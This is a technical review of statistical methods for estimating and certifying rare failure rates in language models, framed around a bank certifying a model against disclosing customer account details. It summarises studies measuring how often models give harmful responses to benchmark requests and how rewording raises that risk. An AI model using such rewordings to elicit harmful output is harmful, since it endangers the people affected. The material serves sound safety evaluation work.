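Arief and colleagues propose a way to avoid undetected underestimates when testing self-driving cars, where failure rates are far lower. Their method assumes orthogonal monotonicity: if one set of conditions causes a crash, any set that is at least as extreme in every respect does too. So if the car passes a test, it also passes every milder one, and a single run can rule out failures in a whole region.

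The method first runs the simulator on points from any sampler, such as the cross-entropy method. It then treats every point that the passing runs don't rule out as a possible crash. The set of possible crashes contains every real crash, so its probability is at least the true crash probability. A neural network gives the set a simpler boundary without excluding any possible crash. Importance sampling then estimates the set's probability, using a proposal with one component for each point where a crash is locally most likely. This stage needs no more simulator runs, because the network is used to check whether a point is in the set.

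In one experiment, a car followed another whose driver made 15 random changes of speed in 60 seconds. Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 simulator runs, about 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. They estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months. The drawback is that the method's upper bounds are conservative. In a test with a random walk, they were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

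The researchers prove that the required sample size grows slowly as crashes become rarer, and that with a sample of that size the estimate is unlikely to fall far below the true rate. The theorem does not give the number of runs needed for a particular threshold, so a certificate would also need an explicit confidence bound. The bound also depends on monotonicity, which the researchers supported for the driving test by plotting pairs drawn from 5 of the 15 inputs.

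Language models violate this assumption even in simple arithmetic. Gemini got 35 × 43 wrong but had few or no failures with larger numbers in the same template, and gpt-oss had far more trouble with 2/7 than with 3/7. Free text has no obvious order from mild to extreme, and the same message can pass once and fail the next time. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a representation of the inputs in which failures are monotone, but leave this to future work. Without such a representation, a pass on one prompt doesn't rule out failures on others, and the bank still has to draw most of its queries from the original distribution.

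## Estimating rare responses to a given prompt

Choosing prompts carefully saves no queries if every message in the bank's archive has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disclosure. An evaluator who knows the model's token probabilities can still estimate this risk with fewer queries, by drawing responses from a second model that fails more often and correcting for the difference between the two models' response probabilities.

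### Risk per prompt and risk over the archive

The bank's failure rate p is the average of q(x) over all messages x in the archive, where q(x) is the chance that a response to x fails. If q(x) is 1 in 10,000 for 90% of messages, 1 in 1,000 for 9%, and 1 in 20 for 1%, the failure rate is 0.00009 + 0.00009 + 0.0005, or 0.68 in 1,000.

The variance of one verdict has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var[q(X)] + E[q(X)(1 − q(X))].

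Var[q(X)] is the part of the variance that comes from differences between messages. The rest comes from random variation between responses to the same message. Measuring q(x) exactly for every sampled message removes only this second part. It is all of the variance if every message is equally likely to cause a failure, and none of it if one message in a thousand always causes a failure and the others never do.

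Knowing each message's exact risk therefore does not reduce the number of messages a certificate needs. The bank would still have to sample 2,995 messages and find a risk of zero every time, because a bad model might fail on only 1 message in 1,000. It would need 299 messages if it could first prove that no message has a risk above 1 in 10, because a model at the threshold would then have to be at risk on at least 1 message in 100.

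Many prompts have a small but nonzero risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreak text. For each request, they first judged one response generated by always taking the most likely next token, and then 10,000 random responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, most likely tokens | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
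|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Checking one response per prompt misses most of the prompts that can produce a failure. It would still give an unbiased estimate of the average risk if the response were random, so the bank's one response per message is enough for a certificate.

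In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) formalised the problem of estimating rates too low to measure by counting, but in their version the input is random. They asked how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice for the next one. The model always outputs its top choice, so q(x) is either 0 or 1. For reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions through small transformers. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and ask how often the response is harmful.

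### Reweighting responses from another model

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An evaluator can therefore calculate how likely the target model was to write a response that another model produced. Suppose an altered copy of the bank's model discloses account details much more often, and that only three responses to a particular message are possible:

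| Response | Probability, target model | Probability, altered copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |
| Quotes the account record | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 |
| Summarises the account record | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 |

The weight is the target's probability divided by the copy's. The bank draws k responses from the copy and calculates

(1/k) Σ [target probability / copy probability] · f_i,

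which is the weighted estimator from the previous section, with responses in place of prompts. Half of the copy's responses fail and each failure counts 0.002, so the average is 0.001, the target's true risk. With 100 responses from the copy, the estimate has a relative standard error of 10%. Plain sampling from the target would need 99,900 responses for the same precision.

This requires token probabilities as well as verdicts, because the probabilities show how much rarer each failing response is under the target than under the copy. Verdicts alone would show only that the copy fails half the time, which reveals nothing about the target.

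The estimate is this precise because the copy makes both kinds of disclosure 500 times more likely. If the copy instead produced the quoted record 49.99% of the time and the summary only 0.01% of the time, 100 responses would contain no summary in 99% of runs, and the estimate would usually be about 20% too low. It is harder to keep the weights even for long responses, because small differences multiply. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 190 million.

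Token probabilities can also help without a second model. Suppose a response fails if it contains one particular token. The evaluator draws ordinary responses and, for each one, adds up the probability that the model gave this token at each step, stopping if the token appears. On average, these sums equal the failure probability exactly, and every response contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation for its reference values. For the rarest events it reports in 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small, the calculation's relative standard error was 0.74%. For an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, counting occurrences would take about 100 billion responses to reach a relative standard error of 10%. The calculation does not work when a judge has to read the whole response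 to decide whether it fails.

### How accurate the tail-risk estimates are

Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of each target model as the proposal. They choose the copy's settings on 10% of the requests, then use the same copy for all of them. They mainly compare estimates from 1,000 reweighted responses per request with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report that the reweighted estimates generally agree with the ordinary ones while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no failures 95% of the time. They plot the errors but do not give one overall figure.

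The ordinary samples give only imprecise estimates of such low rates. Ten failures in 10,000 responses put the risk between 0.48 and 1.8 in 1,000 at 95% confidence (the paper misprints the upper limit as 0.18 in 1,000). A single failure puts it between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. Agreement with these estimates therefore cannot show that the reweighted estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten.

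The researchers also exclude every request that produced no failure in its 10,000 ordinary responses. This removes 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3, the models most like a candidate for the bank's certificate. It also distorts the remaining reference values. A request with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 responses, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

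A second set of tests covered sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 innocuous questions for each behaviour and two target models. Reweighting was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. High estimates are easy to check by sampling responses. Within 100 tries, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 61% of a sample of requests with the worst rewording, compared with 11% with the original wording. But the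 researchers also report one risk of 5 in a trillion, and estimates that low can't be confirmed with any feasible number of ordinary responses.

They then used the estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions were close, but the test was probably easier than the bank's problem. If the researchers split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, almost every original request had versions on both sides of the split. In that case, the test measured how well the estimates carry over to new wordings of known requests, but the bank's customers also make new requests.

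### Training the proposal for rarer events

Yang and colleagues train the second model repeatedly on its own output, with a penalty that keeps it close to the target. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with probabilities down to 1 in a billion. Most events were the appearance of a particular token, while others required several tokens or a high score from a profanity classifier.

The method is considered accurate enough when 95% of its estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For 50-token responses and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, meeting this standard took about 1,100 responses after training, compared with 92 million using ordinary sampling. Even including training, the method used about 1/950 as much computation.

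Training costs far more than it saves near the bank's threshold. The events in this table required three particular tokens in a ten-token response from GPT-2 Small:

| True probability | Ordinary responses needed | Responses needed after training | Total computation compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times as much |
| 0.5 in 1,000 | 5,927 | 384 | 11 times as much |
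| 0.1 in 1,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times as much |
| 1.25 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 1/35 as much |

For the single-token events, training alone used 38,400 responses per event, almost 13 times the minimum the bank needs if it sees no failures. An estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten is also too imprecise for the bank, which could not use it to decide whether to pass a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000.

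Neither study gives an upper bound on the risk. Yang and colleagues note that they cannot tell from the observed weights whether the proposal covers failures it has not yet produced. The bank could get a valid bound with the same method it used for prompts. For each new message, it would toss a coin to decide whether the original model or the altered copy writes the whole response, and then apply the betting test to the weighted results. Certifying a model that never fails would then take 5,990 responses instead of 2,995.

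### Splitting a rare failure into stages

An evaluator can also avoid a second model by reaching the failure in stages. If every failure has to pass through events A and B on the way, then

Pr[failure] = Pr[A] · Pr[B given A] · Pr[failure given A and B].

Suppose the bank generates the openings of 1,000 responses to one message, and 100 of them start to answer instead of declining. It continues each of these 100 openings in ten ways, and 100 of the 1,000 continuations name the other customer. It then continues each of those 100 in ten ways, and 100 of the results disclose account details. The estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

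If the samples within each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 16%. Plain sampling would need 37,000 complete responses to match that, and 3,000 would give a relative standard error of 58%. The real error is larger because continuations share their openings. If only one of the 100 openings can lead to a disclosure, the 990 continuations of the other 99 are wasted. The estimate is too low if the model can disclose details without passing through the chosen stages.

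In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Each stage requires the target token's score to come closer to the highest score of any other token. Inputs are hard to change gradually because text is discrete, so they vary the model's internal activations instead, drawing them from a distribution fitted to the activations that real inputs produce. They tested models with one, two and four layers on 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

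On these tokens, Wu and Hilton's importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the target token, and so returned zero. Their alternative, which recombines parts of different activations as if the parts were independent, avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates were centred closer to the true values but varied more from token to token, with some severe underestimates where the fitted distribution was wrong. The reference values are also noisy, because a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

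The best method depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were penalized. When the penalties were about equal, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method did best because it usually overestimated. Overestimates are the safer error for a certificate, but a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound.

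### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that drops some partial responses, copies others, and adjusts their weights to compensate. Suppose the bank has eight partial responses, each with a weight of 1/8, and one looks likely to lead to a disclosure. The method replaces the seven ordinary ones with four draws from among them, each with a weight of 7/32, and replaces the promising one with four copies, each with a weight of 1/32. The original model continues all eight, and the evaluator repeats the regrouping at later checkpoints. The estimate is the total weight of the final responses that fail.

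Regrouping leaves the total weight of each group unchanged, so the estimate is unbiased even if the groups are poorly chosen, but the grouping affects how much the estimate varies. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested several groupings on a small story-writing model, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples. The row for plain sampling is calculated from the reference probability.

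| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |
| Angell and colleagues' reweighting | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
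| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |

(Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a predictor of which partial responses will fail and uses it to steer the sampling.)

Every method's standard deviation is larger than its average estimate, so a single run gives little information about the true probability. The researchers measure a method's gain as the variance of plain sampling divided by the method's variance. The gain ranges from 0.18 for random groups to 2.16 for the best grouping, which uses the model's internal activations at first and the toxicity score later. Reweighting and twisted sequential Monte Carlo have gains of 0.62 and 0.47. These two methods seldom return zero, but a few very high estimates give them a larger variance than plain sampling.

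The average estimates are too uncertain to rank the methods. The reference probability comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so its own relative error is about 28%. (The paper gives 40 runs per method, although the weighted-ensemble zero rates fit 34.)

Liu, Didier and colleagues also compared the methods on StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. For a disinformation request with a reference risk of 2.59%, the average estimate was 2.23% for the weighted ensemble and 1.79% for reweighting. For a request about illegal goods with a reference risk of 0.25%, the average was 0.31% for the ensemble and 0.57% for reweighting, while all five runs of twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero.

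This is weak evidence against reweighting as Angell and colleagues use it, because the alteration had not made failures more common. Only 2.34% of the altered model's responses to the disinformation request were harmful, a lower rate than the original model's. Plain sampling also works well at risks of a few percent. With 1,024 responses, its standard deviation for the disinformation request would be 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for the weighted ensemble.

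The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes after sampling. In another test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for a failure, which raised the true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and reused the old samples. The weighted ensemble with the best-performing groupings estimated 28.5, while reweighting estimated 12.1 because its proposal distribution concentrated on the original kind of failure.

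### Exact lower bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* computes a lower bound on the risk of a harmful response by searching a tree of all possible responses to a prompt, in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the path. The probabilities of the harmful responses found add up to at most the true risk, however unreliable the search is, provided the evaluator counts no response twice.

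The search can stop extending a partial response once it is harmful, if nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the harm. The bank's disclosures meet this condition, but a wrong calculation that the model later corrects does not. Suppose three tokens are enough to disclose a customer's account balance, and the model gives them probabilities of 5%, 20% and 30% in turn. Multiplying these shows that the model fails on this message with a probability of at least 0.3%. Finding a separate harmful sequence with a probability of 0.05% raises this lower bound to 0.35%.

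The lower bound applies only to the sampling settings used to calculate it. In the paper's example, ordinary sampling produced four harmful responses at a temperature of 1.0 and none at 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens rarer.

A lower bound can justify refusing a certificate but not issuing one, because the search can miss harmful responses. Even refusing one requires bounds for many messages. In an archive of 100,000 equally likely messages, a bound of 3.5 in 1,000 for one message shows only that the overall failure rate is at least 3.5 in 100 million. To prove that the overall rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, the messages' bounds would have to add up to more than 100.

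The evaluator could get an exact upper bound for one message by adding up the probabilities of harmless responses instead and subtracting the total from 1. To show that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would need harmless responses that cover at least 99.9% of the probability. This is feasible if the model answers only yes or no. But if the most likely response has 100 tokens with a probability of 90% each, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Every other response is at most this likely, so the evaluator would have to judge more than 37,000 different responses.

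### Access and extra computation

| Method | Access to the target model | Extra computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Text only | None | Estimate and upper bound |
| Reweighting (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Choosing the altered copy, then one pass of the target over each response | Estimate |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, including gradients | Training for each event, 38,400 responses in the single-token tests | Estimate |
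| Splitting in activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Weights | Fitting the activation distribution and resampling at every stage | Estimate, biased if the fit is poor |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu, Didier and colleagues) | Continuing partial responses, plus activations for the best groupings | Grouping or scoring partial responses at every checkpoint | Estimate |
| Exact lower bound | Token probabilities, plus activations to guide the search | Searching the tree and judging partial responses | Lower bound |

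The bank buys Opus as a service and doesn't have its weights, so only the developer could use most of these methods. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method might need only token probabilities and the ability to set the beginning of a response. A weighted ensemble that groups responses by a judge's score needs no token probabilities but more judging. With 3,000 partial responses and five rounds of judging, the bank's Haiku judge would cost about $24 instead of $4.80, even if judging a partial response cost the same as judging a complete one. In the story-writing test, grouping by the score alone had a larger variance than plain sampling.

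## Judge errors, repeated prompts, batches and model changes

The query counts so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes, that every query uses a fresh message, that the evaluator sees each verdict before sending the next query, and that the model does not change during the test. Many evaluations violate at least one of these assumptions, and each violation changes the number of queries needed or the claim they support.

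### False alarms and missed failures

Let s be the judge's detection rate, the share of true failures that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable responses that it flags. If the model's failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

of all responses. Suppose the bank's judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It flags 5.0 responses in 1,000 from a flawless model and 5.9 in 1,000 from a model at the threshold, so the two models look almost the same. If the bank counted every flag as a failure, a flawless model would collect 15 flags in 2,995 queries on average. It would get through without a flag about 3 times in 10 million.

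*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If 0.1% of views go to content that violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 language-model judges in use at the education company MagicSchool, warns that at a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms far outnumber real failures.

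Missed failures make a certificate too favourable. Even if the judge never raises a false alarm, 2,995 clean verdicts limit only the rate of failures that it detects:

| Detection rate | Chance that a model at the threshold passes 2,995 queries | Clean queries needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 2,995 |
| 90% | 6.7% | 3,328 |
| 80% | 9.1% | 3,744 |
| 50% | 22% | 5,990 |
| 20% | 55% | 14,978 |

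The last row is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of agents that carry out transactions in multi-turn conversations, and uses a detection rate of about 20%. At that rate, if a judge flags 10% of turns and never raises a false alarm, about half the turns are defective. The paper calls this only an illustration, because it measured detection per failure type, not per turn.

### The correction in *Noisy but Valid*

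An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the equation above for the failure rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The correction removes the bias but leaves the extra noise from false alarms. Even if the bank knew s and f exactly, it would need about 58,000 verdicts to certify a flawless model 90% of the time. For a model at half the threshold, it would need about 242,000, compared with 25,495 from a perfect judge.

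In practice the evaluator has to estimate both rates. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this with a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. They convert the threshold on failures into a threshold on flags, ε′ = f + (s − f)ε, using the estimated s and f. At 95% confidence, they certify the model if the judge's flagged rate on a separate, larger sample is below

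ε′ − 1.645 · √( ε′(1 − ε′)/n_J + ε²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − ε)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ).

Here n_J is the number of verdicts in the larger sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable responses in the calibration set. The first term under the root accounts for sampling error in the larger sample, and the other two account for errors in the estimates of s and f. Collecting more judge verdicts shrinks only the first term.

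Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control false certification in finite samples, but their theorem is weaker. It bounds the probability of false certification by the chosen level plus a term of order 1/√n_J + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, with an unspecified constant. If the calibration set contains ten failures (n₁ = 10), 1/√n₁ alone is 0.32, so the theorem does not establish a 5% limit. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future remedy.

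Their synthetic example uses a failure threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. With 100 labels, the bank would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures from a model at the bank's own threshold, and without failures it could not estimate the judge's detection rate. Even if the bank already knew that rate and had unlimited judge verdicts, it would need about 53,000 human labels to estimate the false-alarm rate accurately enough to certify a flawless model 90% of the time. Without the judge, it could certify the same model with 2,995 human labels.

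Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which their test misses fewer good models than a direct test on the same human labels. For a model at half the bank's threshold and a judge with a 90% detection rate, the judge's false-alarm rate must be below about 1 in 4,400. In their experiments, methods that correct the judge's verdicts, as described earlier for surrogate scores, usually missed fewer good models than their test did.

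Using a judge often doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, even when errors are common. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of a target model and a judge on MMLU-Pro, and calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking random answers for only 6 of them. The best pair needed about 31% fewer labels, not counting the work of finding enough right and wrong answers for the calibration. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, no pair reduced the number of labels.

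*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels and many judge labels with limits on how bad the judge can be. At the bank's threshold, those limits would have to be very tight. If the bank knows only that the judge's false-alarm rate is between 0.4% and 0.6%, a flagged rate of 0.5% is compatible with a failure rate of 1.1 in 1,000, no matter how many verdicts the bank collects.

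### Checking every flag

The bank doesn't need to estimate the false-alarm rate if a person reviews every flagged response. The judge would flag about 17 of 3,328 responses from a flawless model, and a person could review those in about half an hour at two minutes each. If the person finds no real failure and the judge's detection rate is at least 90%, the bank can issue its certificate.

The bank also needs evidence for the 90% detection rate. If it runs the judge on 36 known disclosures and the judge flags all of them, the detection rate is at least 90% with 97.5% confidence. That leaves the other 2.5 percentage points of permitted error for the queries, which raises the number of queries required to 4,097. The bank then needs about 20 reviews and 36 known disclosures, instead of the 100 hours of labelling that a direct test would take.

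The 36 disclosures are hard to obtain. People would have to label about 36,000 randomly sampled responses from a model at the threshold to find that many. The bank could write disclosures itself or take them from a weaker model, but it would then be assuming that the judge detects the new model's disclosures equally well.

When people review the flags, a missed failure matters more than a false alarm. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* describes panels of judges that stop at the first passing verdict, so a response fails only if every judge flags it. This suits a company that has to keep alerts manageable. For a certificate, the bank should instead review a response if any judge flags it. With two judges whose errors are independent, this rule detects 99% of failures and leads to about 30 reviews in 3,025 queries, compared with 81% detection if both judges must flag a response.

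Asking the same judge to rate an item repeatedly helps much less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on the VerifyBench dataset that ten ratings of one item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. This is because a judge that misreads an item once tends to misread it again.

### Several responses to one prompt

The model's responses to one message are correlated in the same way. If the bank draws m messages and collects k responses to each, the usual measure of how much information they contain is the effective sample size

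n_eff = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between messages. It ranges from 0, when all messages are equally likely to fail, to 1, when each message either always or never fails.

Suppose the bank sends 600 messages five times each, and 1 message in 500 causes a failure half the time. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ρ is about 0.5, and the 3,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 1,000. The model would have a 31% chance of producing no failures, compared with 5% if the bank sent 3,000 different messages once each.

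Measured correlations between responses to the same prompt are often high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95.

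Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. This is impossible when there are no failures, because the data then contain no information about the correlation ρ. The safe choice is to count messages instead of responses. The bank's 600 messages then support an upper bound of about 1 in 200 on the failure rate, however many times the bank repeats each message.

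A report also has to state what it counts, such as prompts or responses. In Kaur's example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. These counts give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful response, but they are not enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

### When repeats pay

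For estimating an average, repeats make sense when a new prompt costs much more than another response. If a prompt costs c_p and a response c_g, the number of responses per prompt that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is, by Zhou and colleagues' formula,

√( (1 − ρ)/ρ · c_p/c_g ).

The bank's archived messages cost nothing, so it should use each one once. If an expert writes agent tasks for $10 each and a session costs $0.705, the best number of sessions per task is about four when the correlation between sessions on the same task is 0.5, and one when it is 0.9. On the programming problems, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend running each problem two or three times, mainly to measure the correlation, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

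Repeating prompts also helps an evaluator find prompts that a model fails only occasionally. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two models 5,694 risky requests, first 5 times and then 150 times each.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
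| Prompts with a failure, 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |

Sampling thirty times as many responses barely changed the estimated failure rate but found two to three times as many failing prompts. Some of these may be judge errors, since the judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of 200 responses. For Gemma, 214 prompts failed only in the longer run. The judge would produce that many false alarms if it wrongly flagged 1 in 3,900 responses, spread evenly over all prompts.

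### A fixed set of prompts or a wider population

Suppose the bank sends 1,000 messages three times each and sees no failures. That is enough for a certificate covering only those 1,000 messages, because even the hardest bad model to catch, one that fails equally often on every message, has just under a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 queries. A certificate for the whole archive needs more evidence, because if a model always fails on 1 message in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the messages it fails on.

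Intervals that ignore this distinction can be wrong for both purposes. Zhou and colleagues calculated an ordinary binomial interval from all 495 runs of each model. At the median, this interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems they used.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that getting the narrower interval requires more than one run per task. If half the tasks always pass and the other half always fail, one run of each gives the exact score. But the same results could come from tasks that each pass half the time, in which case the score is partly luck. A valid interval has to allow for both cases until repeated runs distinguish them, so with one run per task it stays wide even when the score is exact.

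*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for a fixed set of problems from the number of successes on each. Among all possible distributions of success probabilities over the problems, the method keeps those whose predicted counts are close enough to the observed ones, given how much the counts would vary under that distribution. The guarantee holds for any number of problems and runs, and for many quantities at once, such as the average success rate or the share of problems that the model solves at least half the time. In Ye's simulations, these intervals always reached their stated coverage, while a standard bootstrap fell short in 41 of 135 settings.

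Such data cannot give a useful upper bound on the share of messages that could ever cause a disclosure, because a message that causes no disclosure in 100 responses may still cause one in 10,000. Extending the result to new prompts also requires a wider interval. For a set of 1,000 prompts, one of Ye's extensions would add 0.047 to each side, which is 47 times the bank's threshold, if it used half of the 5% error.

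### Running queries in parallel

The sequential tests can stop after any query, but an evaluator who sends queries in batches pays for the whole last batch. If the stopping point is equally likely to fall anywhere in a batch of b queries, the test uses about b/2 more queries than necessary. Suppose each query is a one-hour agent session that costs $0.705, and the SPRT needs 16,800 sessions on average.

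| Sessions per batch | Average elapsed time | Average extra sessions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 days | 0 | $0 |
| 100 | 7 days | 50 | $35 |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 500 | $350 |
| 5,000 | 4 hours | 2,500 | $1,760 |

The whole test costs about $11,800, so batches of 1,000 add only 3%.

With the half bet, the bank can batch its queries without needing extra ones for a model that earns its certificate. The earliest possible certificate comes after 5,987 queries, so the first batch can be that large. Each later batch has about 1,386 queries for every failure in the previous one, and the bank issues the certificate after the first batch with no failures. On average, a model at half the threshold needs 19,500 queries, the same number as if the bank had sent them one by one, and fewer than five batches. With the batch discount, Opus and its Haiku judge cost about $133, compared with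 $173 for the discounted fixed design and $228 for the SPRT at full price.

Bad models take more queries to test this way. A model that fails 1 time in 200 would use all 5,987 queries in the first batch, while the SPRT rejects it after 860 on average. A first batch of 1,000 would contain enough failures for the SPRT to reject about 70% of such models.

The bank must process verdicts in the order it sent the queries, not the order the verdicts return. If disclosures take longer to write than refusals, the passes come back first. An evaluator who sends 10,000 queries and certifies the model after the first 2,995 passes could approve a model at the threshold every time, because its ten or so failures have not yet returned. When the bank processes verdicts in sending order, the betting test stays valid within a batch, and a later failure in the same batch does not cancel the certificate.

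Queries in one batch may also share a fault. Zhou and colleagues ran all their tests as batch jobs, and they acknowledge that caching or changes at the provider would break the independence their model assumes.

### When the model changes

A test applies to one model. Suppose the half bet has reached a wealth of 15 after about 5,400 clean queries when the provider replaces the model with one whose failure rate is at the threshold. The bank needs only 575 more clean queries for a certificate, and the new model has a 56% chance of passing them all. It could also fail a query, recover and still be certified. With those runs included, Ville's inequality only guarantees that the chance of a false certificate is at most 15/20, or 75%. The bank therefore has to restart from a wealth of 1 after every update, and it needs the provider to keep a version of the model fixed during the test.

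Evidence about the old model applies to the updated one only under an assumption about how much the update changed. If the bank assumes that an update raises the failure rate by at most 1 in 5,000, it can certify the old model at 0.8 in 1,000, which takes 3,744 clean queries, and extend the certificate to the new model at 1 in 1,000. Showing by random comparison that the update turned no more than 1 response in 5,000 from a pass into a failure would take 14,978 clean comparisons, whereas certifying the new model from scratch takes 2,995 clean queries. The assumption is therefore useful only if the bank has another reason to believe it, such as knowing that the update changed only the billing system.

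The judge's error rates may also depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Gemma 4 31B to judge biology answers from two models. The judge's acceptance rate was 0.53 higher for right answers than for wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.18 higher when they came from Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration for both models can reverse which one appears more accurate, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons.

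At the bank's threshold, a much smaller change is enough. Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4% on a new model that fails 2 times in 1,000. The old calibration then gives a corrected estimate of about 0.9 in 1,000, so a model with twice the permitted failure rate appears to meet the threshold.

### Many versions and many properties

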